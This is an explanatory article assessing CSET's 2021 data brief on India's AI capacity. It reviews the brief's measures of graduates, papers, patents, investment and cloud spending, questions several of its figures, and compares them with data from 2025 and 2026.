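# CSET's 2021 report "Mapping India's AI Potential"

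## What the report is and how it measured India

*Mapping India's AI Potential* (2021) is a data brief on India's capacity in artificial intelligence (AI), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Chahal, Abdulla and colleagues measured India in five categories: talent, research, patents, companies and investment, and cloud computing (computing power rented over a network from a provider's data centres). They compared most of the results with figures for the United States and China. India did well on numbers of engineers and research papers but poorly on doctorates and computing power. Chahal and colleagues argued that India was a valuable technology partner for the United States.

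### CSET, its funders and the authors

CSET opened in early 2019 inside Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service to give policymakers analysis of new technologies and their security consequences. Most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that gave $55 million over five years to launch it. CSET announced that later grants raised the total to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

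Open Philanthropy explained why it funded CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected governments to make major decisions about AI and wanted them to have good advice, and it worried that national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents. It also listed CSET's goals, one of which was to assess technology in countries of interest to US policy communities, as the India report does.

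CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million and also names Google.org and Microsoft. Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing, one of the report's subjects, to Indian companies, but CSET thanked neither among its supporters when it announced the larger grant. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) no longer includes Open Philanthropy among the donors for 2025.

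The lead author, Husanjot Chahal, was a research analyst at CSET who had earlier worked on South Asian security at research organisations in New Delhi, according to CSET's page for an event about the report. Sara Abdulla was a data research analyst, Ilya Rahkovsky a data scientist, and Jonathan Murdick, who appears under another first name in some listings, a research intern. Five outside reviewers read the draft. Two of them, Raymond Perrault and Saurabh Mishra, had helped write Stanford's *AI Index 2019*, the source of some of the report's opening figures on India.

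"Mapping India's AI Potential" is intended as a primer for anyone who wants to estimate India's strengths and weaknesses in AI, above all what India would contribute to work with stronger AI powers. Chahal and colleagues probably wrote mainly for American officials. Their summary begins by calling India "a vital strategic partner for the United States", and CSET's *Who We Are* describes the centre's staff as advisers to national security policymakers. CSET also describes itself as nonpartisan and does not advocate policies, though its researchers may assess which actions would promote security. Chahal and colleagues did so, recommending that India build a central cloud facility for AI and that the two countries work together.

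### The gap the authors saw

In 2021, Chahal and colleagues wrote that there was no "single, holistic assessment" of India's AI capabilities. The existing evidence was scattered and mixed. The *AI Index 2019*, which used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how common AI skills were in each country's workforce, ranked India first, at about 2.6 times the global average. Chahal and colleagues quoted this figure but warned in an endnote that India might rank so high only because it lacked people with other high-tech skills. An Indian government paper from January 2020 described the country's computing facilities as "islands of modest excellence", unsuited to large-scale AI work.

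In June 2018 the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which prioritised healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and mobility. The strategy was groundwork for later policy, and NITI Aayog deliberately left out how India would carry out the plans and what they would cost. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees over five years for a national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, according to PIB, the government's press office.

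Chahal and colleagues treated India as one unit and compared it with other countries. A later policy brief from the Indian Institute of Science, IISc (2026), also draws on research output, startups, investment and infrastructure, but it maps AI activity within India by state, city and institution.

### Five categories, five proxies

"Mapping India's AI Potential" gives two reasons for its choice of categories. Analysts widely regard all five as necessary for AI development, and they matched CSET's existing lines of research. The report cites three earlier reports as precedents, whose titles concern China's AI ambitions, the comparative advantage of the United States, and a race between China, the European Union and the United States. The categories therefore came largely from the study of the leading powers, and the report applied them to a country with far less money for research.

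Each category relies on a countable proxy because nobody can measure "AI talent" or "innovation" directly. Chahal and colleagues reasoned that graduates determine the quality and supply of the domestic workforce, papers indicate research strength, and patents show research turning into inventions that could become products. They treated private investment as a sign of the commercial sector's health and growth, and included computing power because AI systems run on it.

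"Mapping India's AI Potential" took its graduate figures from government statistics published by the All India Survey on Higher Education, China's Ministry of Education and the US National Center for Education Statistics. Its research figures came from CSET's merged corpus, a deduplicated collection of scholarly papers from several databases. The patent figures came from a CSET database built on classifications by the firm 1790 Analytics, and the investment figures from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their funding. The cloud computing market figures came from NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association, and Gartner, a research firm.

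| Category | What the authors counted | Source | Years | Headline result for India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | Engineering graduates with master's degrees and doctorates | Government statistics of India, China and the United States | 2016–17 for the comparison between countries; 2015–19 for AI-related fields within India | Almost twice as many master's graduates as the United States, but less than a third as many doctorates |
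| Research | AI-relevant papers with at least one author at an organisation in India | CSET's merged corpus | 2010–19 | 84,384 papers, fourth in the world |
| Patents | AI patent families (all documents on one invention) first filed in India | CSET database built on 1790 Analytics classifications | 2002–19 | Eighth in the world |
| Companies and investment | Equity investment in privately held AI companies | Crunchbase | 2015–19 | 361 companies; investment nearly tripled after 2018 |
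| Cloud computing | Spending on public cloud services | NASSCOM and Gartner | 2016–20, with forecasts to 2022 | $2.5 billion in 2018, or 6 percent of IT spending against a world average of 7.9 percent |

### Why data is missing

Most lists of what AI needs include data, because developers train AI systems on it. Chahal and colleagues accepted this but left data out because the data a project needs depends on its task. Hospital scans, for example, don't help a team that wants to recognise spoken Tamil. A national total would have to use a broad stand-in, such as population or the number of digital activities, and they thought this could mislead. Population alone would put India at or near the top of any table, even if its researchers couldn't obtain any usable data. For this point, they cited a CSET paper on data in military AI that Chahal had co-written the year before.

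The argument against using population as a proxy for data is sound, but it also applies, though less strongly, to two measures the report kept. Engineering degrees are a broad proxy for AI talent, and cloud spending is a broad proxy for AI computing. An engineering graduate has at least some of the relevant training, whereas a large population may produce no usable data.

Leaving data out also meant that none of the report's five measures covered one of the main obstacles to Indian AI listed in its introduction, the lack of a data ecosystem that gives access to useful data. Chahal and colleagues suggested a study of how India manages its data to address this omission, but left it for future work. Four years later, data was one of three gaps named in the title of Suri's (2025) paper for the think tank Carnegie India, *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle: Talent, Data, and R&D*.

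### A list of indicators, with no overall score

Many comparisons of countries produce a ranking. The index from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, OECD (2026), combines many indicators into one measure of national AI capability. Such indexes usually put every indicator on a common scale, multiply each by a weight and add up the results, so the total depends heavily on the weights. In the CSET figures, India ranked fourth by AI papers and eighth by AI patent families. The average of those two ranks is 5 if papers get three quarters of the weight and 7 if patents do.

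Chahal and colleagues gave no overall score. They reported each measure in its own units, with a world rank where they had one, and left readers to decide what mattered most. Their figures would not have supported a combined score, because the data on papers and patents cover many countries while the table of engineering graduates covers three. The graduate comparison also covers one year, while the counts of papers and patents are totals over ten and eighteen years, which favours countries that started early.

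"Mapping India's AI Potential" makes one comparison across its five categories, calling cloud computing India's least advanced. This is a judgement, since a rank in patents and a share of IT spending have no common scale. It is a reasonable one, though, because India fell below the world average on the cloud measure and the report had other supporting evidence. In November 2020, India had three of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, compared with 215 for China and 113 for the United States.

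### The limits the authors stated

Chahal and colleagues wrote that even all five of their proxies together were an imperfect measure of progress in AI. The three governments classify degrees differently, and China does not publish a separate count of computer science graduates. The report therefore counts all engineering graduates as AI talent, including civil and mechanical engineers. Some research is never published, the databases may miss some papers in languages other than English, and the number of papers is a weak indicator of their quality.

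Patent counts can understate invention, because some companies keep their inventions secret, especially where they doubt that the courts will protect them. They can also overstate it, because other companies file many weak patents. The investment figures exclude publicly traded companies and internal AI spending by companies whose main business is something else. The second exclusion probably matters a good deal in India. The largest holder of Indian AI patents in CSET's data was Tata Sons, the parent of a conglomerate, and the investment figures would miss any AI work that such a group funded itself.

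These faults skew the results in different directions. Counting every engineer makes India look stronger, while leaving out secret inventions and big companies' internal budgets makes it look weaker. The same omissions affect the United States and China, and CSET could not estimate which country's figures they distorted most.

CSET had the least confidence in its computing figures, which came mainly from third parties. NASSCOM and Gartner disclosed little about how they had collected and analysed their data. An endnote adds that spending on cloud services excludes data centres that companies run for themselves, and that nobody can tell how much of the spending supports AI. The 2018 total of $2.5 billion is NASSCOM's, but for the 2020 total of roughly $3.16 billion CSET cited announcements made that November and December by Gartner and another research firm, IDC. CSET concluded that India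 had missed even NASSCOM's cautious forecast of $3.9 billion, though part of that shortfall may come from the sources defining "cloud spending" differently.

### From the report to the Country Activity Tracker

CSET reused three of the report's five measures in the *Country Activity Tracker*, a public online tool released in August 2022 that reports AI research, patents and investment by country. Chahal and Abdulla helped design the tool and Rahkovsky helped conceive it, according to the credits in its documentation from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's project for public data tools. The tool's original methodology page justifies the three indicators in nearly the same words as the India report, and its first version used the same kinds of source: a merged corpus of papers, patent data that included 1790 Analytics, and Crunchbase.

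The definitions have changed since 2021, however. For the India report, CSET identified AI companies by searching their Crunchbase descriptions for keywords. The first version of ETO's *Country Activity Tracker* also included companies that Crunchbase tagged as AI and companies that had published AI research or held AI patents. The tracker's count of Indian AI companies is therefore not comparable with the report's 361, and a higher count would not by itself show growth. CSET's data team runs the tracker and last updated it in December 2025.

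The developers dropped two measures, talent and computing power. They acknowledged on the first "about" page of CSET's *Country Activity Tracker* that the tool lacked some of the indicators AI development requires. They probably dropped them for practical reasons. CSET already held large datasets on papers, patents and companies, and an automated process now recalculates the figures, normally every month, according to ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*. The graduate and cloud figures had come from government surveys and market reports, which someone would have to gather and reconcile by hand for each country. CSET has since built a separate tool for talent, PATHWISE, but it covers only the United States.

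## Research papers and patents

India ranked fourth in the world by AI papers and eighth by AI patents, but only 15th by citations to its papers. All three ranks depend on CSET's rules for classifying work as AI and assigning it to a country.

### How CSET counted papers

CSET started from its merged corpus of 109.8 million papers from 2010 to 2019, which Chahal and colleagues estimated was more than 90 percent of the world's scholarly output for those years. CSET trained a model to pick out the papers about AI.

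The model's training data came from arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. Authors and editors assign each arXiv paper to subject categories, and the model learned to predict those categories. According to the methodology page of CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, CSET then ran the model on the whole corpus and marked a paper as AI-relevant if it would probably have received an AI category on arXiv. The definition of AI therefore depends on how arXiv's authors and editors categorize papers. A hospital study that applies a standard image classifier, for example, could be either counted or excluded.

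The model works only on English text, so CSET searched for key phrases to find Chinese papers. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* also recommends combining these methods. Both could miss an AI paper written entirely in Japanese or German. Indian researchers publish mostly in English, so this probably helped India a little against Japan and Germany, which both ranked below it.

CSET counted each AI-relevant paper once for every country where at least one author worked, regardless of nationality. A paper by two researchers in Bengaluru, one in Boston and one in Paris therefore added one paper each to the totals for India, the United States and France. A paper by an Indian citizen at Stanford with no co-author in India did not count toward India's total.

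### India's output and its growth

By CSET's count, India produced 84,384 AI papers from 2010 to 2019, compared with 471,726 for China and 310,562 for the United States. The world total was about 1.95 million, so authors in India contributed to roughly 4.3 percent of all AI papers.

Chahal and colleagues found India's AI research output impressive because the country spends little on research. India spent $49 billion on research and development in 2015, while in 2017 Japan spent $170 billion and Germany $132 billion. Chahal and colleagues thought it unlikely that India was spending an unusually large share of its research budget on AI, because government reports still recommended more funding for AI research and India ranked third in the world for scientific papers of all kinds. It ranked one place lower for AI papers, which also suggests that AI was not a special strength.

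The largest fields in Indian AI research were pattern recognition, with 23 percent of papers, and computer vision, with 15 percent. Speech recognition stood out more because it made up 5 percent of India's AI papers but only about 2 percent of the world's. Indian authors contributed to about 9 percent of all speech recognition papers, twice India's share of AI papers overall. Chahal and colleagues suggested that India's many languages give researchers more to work on, which is plausible, but they did not check how many of the papers dealt with Indian languages.

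"Mapping India's AI Potential" mislabels its table of growth rates. The table lists "average yearly growth" of 124 percent for machine learning, a rate that would multiply output about 1,400 times in nine years. According to the endnote, the percentage is the difference between the 2019 and 2010 figures, divided by the 2010 figure. India's machine learning papers therefore grew to 2.24 times their 2010 number by 2019, or by about 9 percent a year.

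Indian AI researchers rarely collaborated with foreign co-authors, but they were becoming less isolated. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of Indian AI papers grew by 39 percent, while the number with American co-authors grew by 180 percent and the number with co-authors from the rest of the world grew by 195 percent.

The 39 percent growth figure looks low. Analytics India Magazine reported that India published 17,000 AI papers in 2023, up from fewer than 4,000 ten years earlier. CSET counted 84,384 papers in total, so if annual output grew steadily by only 39 percent, India must already have published about 7,000 in 2010. CSET probably used a broader definition of AI, which would raise its counts for the early years and make growth look slower.

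### How often Indian researchers worked with foreigners

Only 16 percent of India's AI papers had a co-author in another country, the lowest share among the ten largest producers. India therefore gained little from CSET's method of giving each co-author's country full credit for a paper. The United Kingdom, which ranked just ahead of India, had 13,698 papers with an American co-author, slightly more than all of India's papers with any foreign co-author. If CSET had split the credit for each paper between countries, the United Kingdom would have lost more than India, and India might have ranked third.

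The 16 percent share of papers with a foreign co-author is hard to reconcile with the report's other figures. Sixteen percent of 84,384 papers is about 13,500, but Chahal and colleagues also counted 10,304 collaborations with "the rest of the world combined". They wrote that India's 5,339 papers with American co-authors were more than half of this number. If the 10,304 includes the American papers, the share was only about 12 percent.

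One of the report's tables separates collaborations with the United States, China and the rest of the world, and 10,304 is more likely the total for the rest of the world alone. Adding the papers with American co-authors gives 15,643, even without those with Chinese co-authors. This sum can exceed 13,500 because a paper with both American and French co-authors is counted twice. If 10,304 excludes the American column, Americans took part in about 40 percent of India's internationally co-authored papers (those with authors at organisations in at least two countries), not 52 percent.

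Both shares are far above the 22 percent that CSET's *Summary of Quad AI* gave a year later for the American share of India's internationally co-authored papers. *Quad AI*, released in May 2022, studied AI research and investment ties among the United States, India, Japan and Australia, which form a security grouping called the Quad. Chahal and Abdulla worked on this study too, and it covered 2010 to 2020, only one year more than the India report. If the number of papers with Americans had stayed at 5,339, a 22 percent share would imply about 24,000 internationally co-authored papers instead of 13,500.

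One more year of data cannot explain the gap. CSET may have become better at matching authors to countries. ETO's *Documentation* for the tracker says that some papers still have no country or the wrong one, and a collaboration looks purely Indian if the foreign author's country is missing. *Quad AI* may also have counted pairs of countries instead of papers, so that a paper from India, the United States and France counted as two collaborations. Both explanations are inferences. If the matching did improve, 16 percent was too low, though other countries' shares would have risen too.

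*Quad AI* also found that China was India's second-largest research partner. This is consistent with the India report, in which every other country had at most about a fifth of the American total, so China could be a distant second. Chahal and Luong, a co-author of *Quad AI*, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of the Quad's Technology Cooperation Hangs in the Balance* that India, Japan and Australia each worked with Americans at least five times as often as with one another. In 2021, Chahal and colleagues described joint papers with China as few and noted that the Indian government was tightening its rules on academic work with China for security reasons.

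Even the collaborations with American institutions were thinly spread. The most productive pair, Carnegie Mellon University and the Indian Institutes of Technology (23 institutes that CSET counted as one), wrote only 74 papers together in ten years.

### Citations, and whether isolation explains them

The evidence for the low impact of India's AI papers is that India ranked 15th by citations. Chahal and colleagues gave the papers' total citations as 18,188,313, or about 215 per paper. That total is almost certainly wrong. Only three countries had published more AI papers than India, so at least eleven of the fourteen countries with more citations had published fewer papers. Each of those eleven would have needed to average more than 215 citations per paper, on papers at most about ten years old.

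CSET may have counted some citations several times when it combined its databases. If this affected all countries equally, the ranking could still be right. Outsiders can't easily check because, according to ETO's *Documentation* for that dataset, licences prevent CSET from releasing the raw corpus.

*Quad AI* casts more doubt on the rank, because it places all four Quad countries in the top ten by citations as well as by papers. One more year of papers is unlikely to have moved India from 15th into the top ten, since new papers have had little time to collect citations. CSET probably corrected its data or ranked the countries by another measure, though this too is an inference. India's 15th place is therefore weak evidence that the world ignored its AI research.

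Chahal and colleagues partly blamed a lack of foreign co-authors for what they saw as the low impact of Indian papers relative to their number. They called this lack a "detriment" to the quality and impact of Indian research, citing a study of young universities that linked international co-authorship to citations. Co-authors abroad can bring skills and equipment, but they also tell their own colleagues about a paper, which may raise citations without improving the research.

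However, papers with foreign co-authors would attract more citations even if collaboration had no effect, because foreign researchers prefer to work with strong partners. Poor conditions in India could also reduce both collaboration and research quality. In surveys, Indian scientists named a lack of funding, bureaucracy and weak institutional support among the barriers to working with foreigners, and each of these would also hurt research done entirely in India.

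The comparison with China gives another reason to doubt that low international collaboration caused the low impact of India's papers. About 8 percent of China's AI papers in CSET's data had an American co-author, not much more than India's 6 percent, yet Chinese papers now receive more citations than those of any other country. A better test would follow the same Indian researchers over time and compare their papers with and without foreign co-authors. Chahal and colleagues did not do this, so their data show at most that low collaboration accompanied low impact.

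### How CSET counted patents

CSET found AI inventions by searching for keywords and for the classification codes that patent offices assign. It counted patent families, so if a company applied for and received a patent on the same invention in India, the United States and Germany, the six documents counted as one invention. According to ETO, each family is dated by its first application anywhere in the world and credited to the country where the inventor filed first.

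India ranked eighth in AI patent families for 2002–19, just ahead of Russia and France. CSET found no Indian AI patent families between 1983 and 2002, when the United States had 3,618 and Japan had 2,747. Chahal and colleagues thought India had caught up impressively but noted that it would rank lower relative to its population or the size of its economy.

India had few AI patent families, probably between 1,400 and 1,800. This estimate is based on the 43 families that concerned transport, or 3 percent of the total, and the 248 that concerned business, or 14 percent. By that estimate, India had about 50 AI papers for every AI patent family, even though the patent count covers eight more years. Chahal and colleagues attributed the imbalance partly to companies' doubts about the courts and partly to cost, since filing a patent is expensive and submitting a paper is often free.

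The largest field in India was personal devices and computing, with 568 patent families. Transport accounted for 24 percent of AI patent families worldwide, mostly because the category includes self-driving vehicles, but for almost none in India.

### Filed in India or owned by Indians

In their summary, Chahal and colleagues called these patents "Indian-owned", but CSET's method can't establish who owns them. CSET assigned each patent owner a country by where the patent was first filed, so a foreign owner who filed first in India would be counted as Indian. On the tracker's methodology page, CSET acknowledges the same limit for the United States, where it can count the patents filed at the American office but not the ones Americans own, and about half of American applications come from abroad.

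Assigning patents to the country where they were first filed can distort India's count in both directions. If a start-up in Pune files first in the United States because its customers are there, the patent counts as American, while a patent that an American company's laboratory in Bengaluru files first in India counts as Indian.

Chahal and colleagues reported that non-residents filed about 68 percent of all patent applications in India in 2017–18. Their share of first filings is probably much lower, because foreign companies often file at home before filing in India, and CSET credits those inventions to the home country. ETO describes first filing as a generally accepted proxy for the inventor's country, but advises against using the tracker to measure patenting by a particular country's inventors. Strictly speaking, India therefore ranked eighth as a place where people first file AI inventions.

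### Did more applications mean more invention?

Applications for AI patents in India rose tenfold from 2012 to 2018. Growth worldwide was roughly similar, so India did not gain much on other countries.

Chahal and colleagues argued that the rise in Indian patenting came mainly from more invention. Applications grew much faster than granted patents from 2014, and they reasoned that grants would have risen too if the patent office had merely been clearing old cases. This rules out the clearing of a backlog, but not the possibility that companies were filing patents on inventions they would once have kept secret or left unprotected. Chahal and colleagues wrote that Indian companies had started to see the benefit of patents. Applicants may also have begun to describe ordinary software as machine learning, which would bring it into CSET's keyword search.

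The gap between applications and grants is weak evidence because it would have appeared even without any change in invention. Applicants in India have 48 months to ask the office to examine an application, and CSET moves a patent family from "application" to "granted" only when an office grants a patent, so CSET still counts many recent inventions as applications. The share that offices eventually grant, or that companies pay to protect abroad, would be a better measure of their quality. India was weak on filings abroad. In 2019 it made 2,053 applications through the main international patent system, in all fields of technology, while the Chinese company Huawei alone made 4,411.

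### India's share in recent data

The newest broad comparison comes from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, known as HAI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these shares of the world total for 2024:

| Measure | India | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 7.6% | 7.3% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Citations to AI papers | Not stated | 12.6% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
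| Granted AI patents | 0.4% | 12.1% | 74.2% | 3.0% |

India thus published slightly more AI papers than the United States, whereas in CSET's data for 2010–19 it had published about a quarter as many. The two sources differ in method. Stanford HAI counted only English-language computer science papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. But a change this large probably reflects real growth in India's relative output.

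India's narrow lead over the United States is less secure because 39 percent of the papers had no known country. That share jumped in 2024, which lowered the others. *India's AI profile rises, but gaps remain, finds Stanford study* (D'Monte, 2025) reported that the previous year's AI Index had put India's share of AI papers for 2023 at 9.2 percent, China's at 23.2 percent and Europe's at 15.2 percent. India's share fell proportionally less than China's or Europe's, so its drop to 7.6 percent does not show that Indian research shrank.

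Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, also used OpenAlex but split credit for each paper between countries. India's share rose substantially by that method too, while China's reached nearly 36 percent in 2025 and the combined share of the United States and European Union fell below 25 percent. China's share is about twice its share in the AI Index, which shows how much these percentages depend on how co-authors and missing addresses are handled.

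India still does much worse among the most influential papers. It contributed to four of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, compared with 46 for the United States and 41 for China, according to Stanford HAI. The growth in paper numbers may also include some with little connection to AI. At a 2024 event in Bengaluru, a researcher complained that studies were winning grants merely by mentioning AI, Analytics India Magazine reported.

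India's 0.4 percent share of granted patents amounts to about 530 in one year. CSET's database held perhaps 1,800 Indian patent families at most for all of 2002–19, and many of those were still only applications. Grants have therefore probably risen, as Chahal and colleagues predicted, but India's share of the world total is still far smaller than its share of papers.

News reports from August 2026 are more favourable. India ranked fifth in the world for patent filings in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, according to Business Standard's *India ranks fifth in GenAI patent filings; China at top* (2026), which drew on a report by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. Das Gupta (2026), in *India Ranks Fifth in GenAI Patents*, reported 929 filings for 2024 and 2025 together and 1,350 for the ten years before, an increase from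 135 a year to about 465. India can rank fifth with only 0.4 percent of granted AI patents because the ranking covers one branch of AI and counts filings, many of which patent offices may yet reject. China also holds three quarters of all granted AI patents, so another country can rank fairly high with very few.

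## Graduates, investment and computing power

Chahal and colleagues measured India's trained workforce, investment and computing power with looser proxies than they used for research papers. They found that India had plenty of engineers, little investment and even less computing power. Investment and computing power have grown sharply since 2021, but India is still short of people with doctorates.

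### Why every engineer counts as AI talent

Analysts often use graduate degrees in computer science and computer engineering as a proxy for AI talent. Chahal and colleagues had to count all engineers instead, because the three governments classify degrees differently. India lists computer engineering under engineering but computer science under a separate field, "IT & computer". The United States has no separate category for computer engineering.

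The count includes civil engineers but probably leaves out Indians with master's degrees in computer science.

In 2016–17, 894,437 people earned bachelor's degrees in engineering in India, compared with 133,790 in the United States. Chahal and colleagues left bachelor's degrees out of their main table because China groups engineering undergraduates with those in natural sciences. India had almost twice as many engineering master's graduates as the United States but less than a third as many doctorates. India produced 31 master's graduates for each engineering doctorate, and the United States produced about six. Because India has roughly four times as many people, it produced only about half as many master's graduates per person.

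Chahal and colleagues blamed the shortage of doctorates on a lack of research centres, qualified teachers and financial support for students. Only 2.5 percent of Indian higher education institutions ran doctoral programmes, according to the government's 2018–19 survey. The shortage probably sustains itself, since universities need people with doctorates to train more of them.

Other figures in "Mapping India's AI Potential" make the gap look smaller. Indians earned an average of 783 engineering doctorates a year in the United States in 2015–17, or 9 percent of the American total, which must therefore have been about 8,700. India awarded an average of 3,686 a year, about 42 percent as many as the United States. India's output rose fast, from 2,785 in 2015 to 4,907 in 2017, so the comparison depends heavily on the year chosen.

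### Do most Indian doctoral students go abroad?

Chahal and colleagues concluded that India produces very few doctoral students, "with most of them going overseas", especially to the United States. Their averages for engineering do not support the claim that most go overseas. They reported that 3,686 people earned engineering doctorates in India each year and 783 Indians earned them in the United States, so those who earned them in the United States made up about 18 percent of the combined total.

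Even counting other destinations, fewer Indians probably earned engineering doctorates abroad than in India. The United States took 36 percent of all Indian students abroad in 2016. If it took the same share of engineering doctoral students, about 2,200 Indians a year earned these doctorates abroad, well below the number in India. For most to have studied abroad, other countries would have had to award Indians more than 2,900 engineering doctorates a year, nearly four times the American number. The claim may be true of the strongest students, or of those in AI, but Chahal and colleagues gave no figures for either group.

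More than 90 percent of Indian graduate students in the United States intended to stay after finishing their degrees. If 90 percent of the 783 did stay, the United States gained the equivalent of about a fifth of India's annual output of engineering doctorates. Chahal and colleagues wrote that the Indian government saw no need to bring them home, because Indian universities could not accommodate them all. They quoted a remark attributed to a former Indian ambassador that "brain drain" is better than a "brain in the drain".

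### AI researchers in 2025

Stanford HAI's 2026 report measures AI talent more directly, using data from the firm Zeki, which identifies people outside China by their AI research, datasets and models. India had 50,460 of these authors and inventors in 2025, second to the United States with 220,520 and slightly ahead of Germany.

Only 18.5 percent of them in India had doctorates, compared with 42 percent in the United States. Among the 21 countries covered, only Brazil had a lower share. About a third of the Indian group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. This fits the degree figures from 2016–17, but it also shows that many people in India do recognised AI work without a doctorate.

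ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) reported that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country. Stanford HAI measured only net departures, the number leaving minus the number arriving, and did not cover China. India had the largest net loss, at 16.9 people. This is a 12-month rolling average, so it probably means about 17 people a month, or 200 a year. That is only 0.4 percent of the researchers counted in India, though the loss would matter more if the best were leaving.

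India's net loss has probably shrunk. The United States has long been the main destination for Indian students, and its net gain on the same measure fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

### How CSET counted AI companies and investment

Crunchbase listed 51,131 Indian companies in February 2021. CSET searched their descriptions for AI keywords and identified 361 privately held companies focused on AI, or 0.7 percent. Because this method depends on how companies describe themselves, it could miss a lender that uses machine learning to assess borrowers but calls itself a finance company, or include a firm that mentions AI mainly to attract investors.

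CSET then added up venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions. Many buyers and investors don't disclose the price, so CSET reported both disclosed investment and estimated investment, which includes estimates for deals without a disclosed price. CSET later explained that for each of these deals it uses the median amount for deals at a similar stage, in the same country and year. For example, if the median disclosed early-stage round in India in 2018 was $1 million, each early-stage round with an undisclosed price would also count as $1 million.

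CSET has to estimate around 40 percent of deal amounts, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026). The estimates could be too high if companies are more willing to announce large deals than small ones. They are also less reliable where there are few deals to compare.

The India report shows the country's yearly investment only in a chart, but CSET's Zachary Arnold had published figures from a slightly different dataset in Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*:

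| AI investment in 2019 | India | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed investment | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| Estimated investment | $1.1 billion | $7 billion | $47 billion |
| Number of deals | 153 | 297 | 1,412 |

Estimated investment in the American market was about 44 times as large as in India's, and investment in the Chinese market was nearly seven times as large. India had about half as many deals as China, but its deals were much smaller. CSET's estimates for deals of undisclosed value made up more than half of India's estimated total, compared with about a quarter of China's.

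### Who invested in Indian AI

Vanian (2021), in *Pay attention to India's future of A.I*, reported CSET's estimates for 2015–19. Deals with Indian investors were worth $1.2 billion, deals with American investors $858 million, and deals with Chinese investors $159 million. Vanian described the American and Chinese figures as the amounts that investors from those countries had invested, but CSET counted the full value of every deal that included at least one investor from the country.

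The three figures therefore overlap. If an Indian fund, an American fund and a Chinese fund together invest $10 million in a start-up in Chennai, the deal adds $10 million to each country's total, even if the Chinese fund paid only $1 million.

Chahal and colleagues checked their result by separating out the deals whose investors all came from one country. These were worth an estimated $793 million for India, $539 million for the United States and $34 million for China. American investors led Chinese ones by about 16 to one in these deals, compared with about five to one in the overlapping figures, so the finding that Americans invested far more than the Chinese holds up well. The exact Chinese contribution is unknown because nearly four fifths of the $159 million came from deals shared with investors from other countries.

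Indian investors took part in more than twice as many deals as American investors, but their deals were smaller, averaging about $3.8 million compared with $6.1 million. They also backed companies at the earliest stages more often. Business services, finance, medicine and sales together attracted over 60 percent of the money, and very little went to companies making products for the military or government.

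### The jump in 2019

"Mapping India's AI Potential" gives two incompatible figures for investment growth in 2019. It reports in one passage that investment nearly tripled after 2018, and in another that investment rose more than 400 percent from 2018 to 2019, which would be more than a fivefold increase.

The second figure probably measures growth from 2015, since it accompanies a chart that shows each year relative to 2015. By Arnold's figures, India's estimated investment in 2019 was 361 percent above its 2015 level, or 461 percent of that level, which a reader of the chart could easily describe as "more than 400 percent". The near tripling is therefore the better figure for 2019 alone.

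Even a tripling of investment is weak evidence of how much new money AI companies had to spend. Chahal and colleagues attributed most of the jump to large mergers and acquisitions, such as the conglomerate Reliance Industries' purchase of Haptik, which makes customer service chatbots. The news report they cited valued that deal at $100 million, about a fifth of all disclosed Indian AI investment in 2019. In an acquisition, much of the price may go to the company's previous owners. The buyer may also fund the company's work, but the price does not show how much it spends on that.

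Counting acquisitions makes India look stronger relative to China. CSET's *Tracking AI Investment*, the study behind the method, found that including them significantly reduced China's share of the world market. Acquisitions do matter, because founders and early investors are more willing to take risks if they can later sell, but a count of venture capital alone would have been a better guide to the money available for building AI.

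### Private investment in 2025

Stanford HAI put private investment in Indian AI companies, excluding acquisitions, at $4.1 billion in 2025, the sixth-highest total in the world. The United States attracted $285.9 billion and China $12.4 billion. India ranked fourth by number of newly funded companies, with 108.

The American total was about 70 times India's, and the Chinese total three times. India has probably fallen further behind the United States since 2019 but gained on China. The change of method probably does not explain India's gain, because leaving out acquisitions should favour China. However, Stanford HAI warned that its figures understate Chinese spending because they exclude state investment funds.

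The amount of AI investment in India is uncertain. Angel One's *India's Share of Global AI Funding Stands at 0.6% in 2025* (2026) reported a total of $1.34 billion from the research firm CB Insights, a third of Stanford HAI's figure. CB Insights' figure for the United States was also lower than Stanford HAI's, but only by about a third. The two sources must differ over which Indian companies or deals count as AI, so a claim about India's share of world investment is hard to interpret without knowing its source.

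Few Indian businesses pay for AI. *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) cites a World Bank survey in which 3.5 percent of Indian firms paid for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1 percent of American firms. The gap in use was proportionally smaller, at 23.4 percent against 42.7 percent, so many Indian firms probably rely on free tools. Start-ups that sell AI to Indian businesses therefore have a small market so far, even if they raise a lot of investment.

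### Cloud spending as a measure of computing power

Computing capacity is hard to compare for countries that don't make their own AI chips. India did not make them, so Chahal and colleagues used cloud spending instead. Companies in India could still rent computing power from providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

"Mapping India's AI Potential" acknowledges that its measure leaves out private data centres. A larger problem is that NASSCOM's definition of cloud spending also included software subscriptions, business process services and security services. A shop that pays for online accounting software therefore raises India's total without giving anyone more computing power to train AI.

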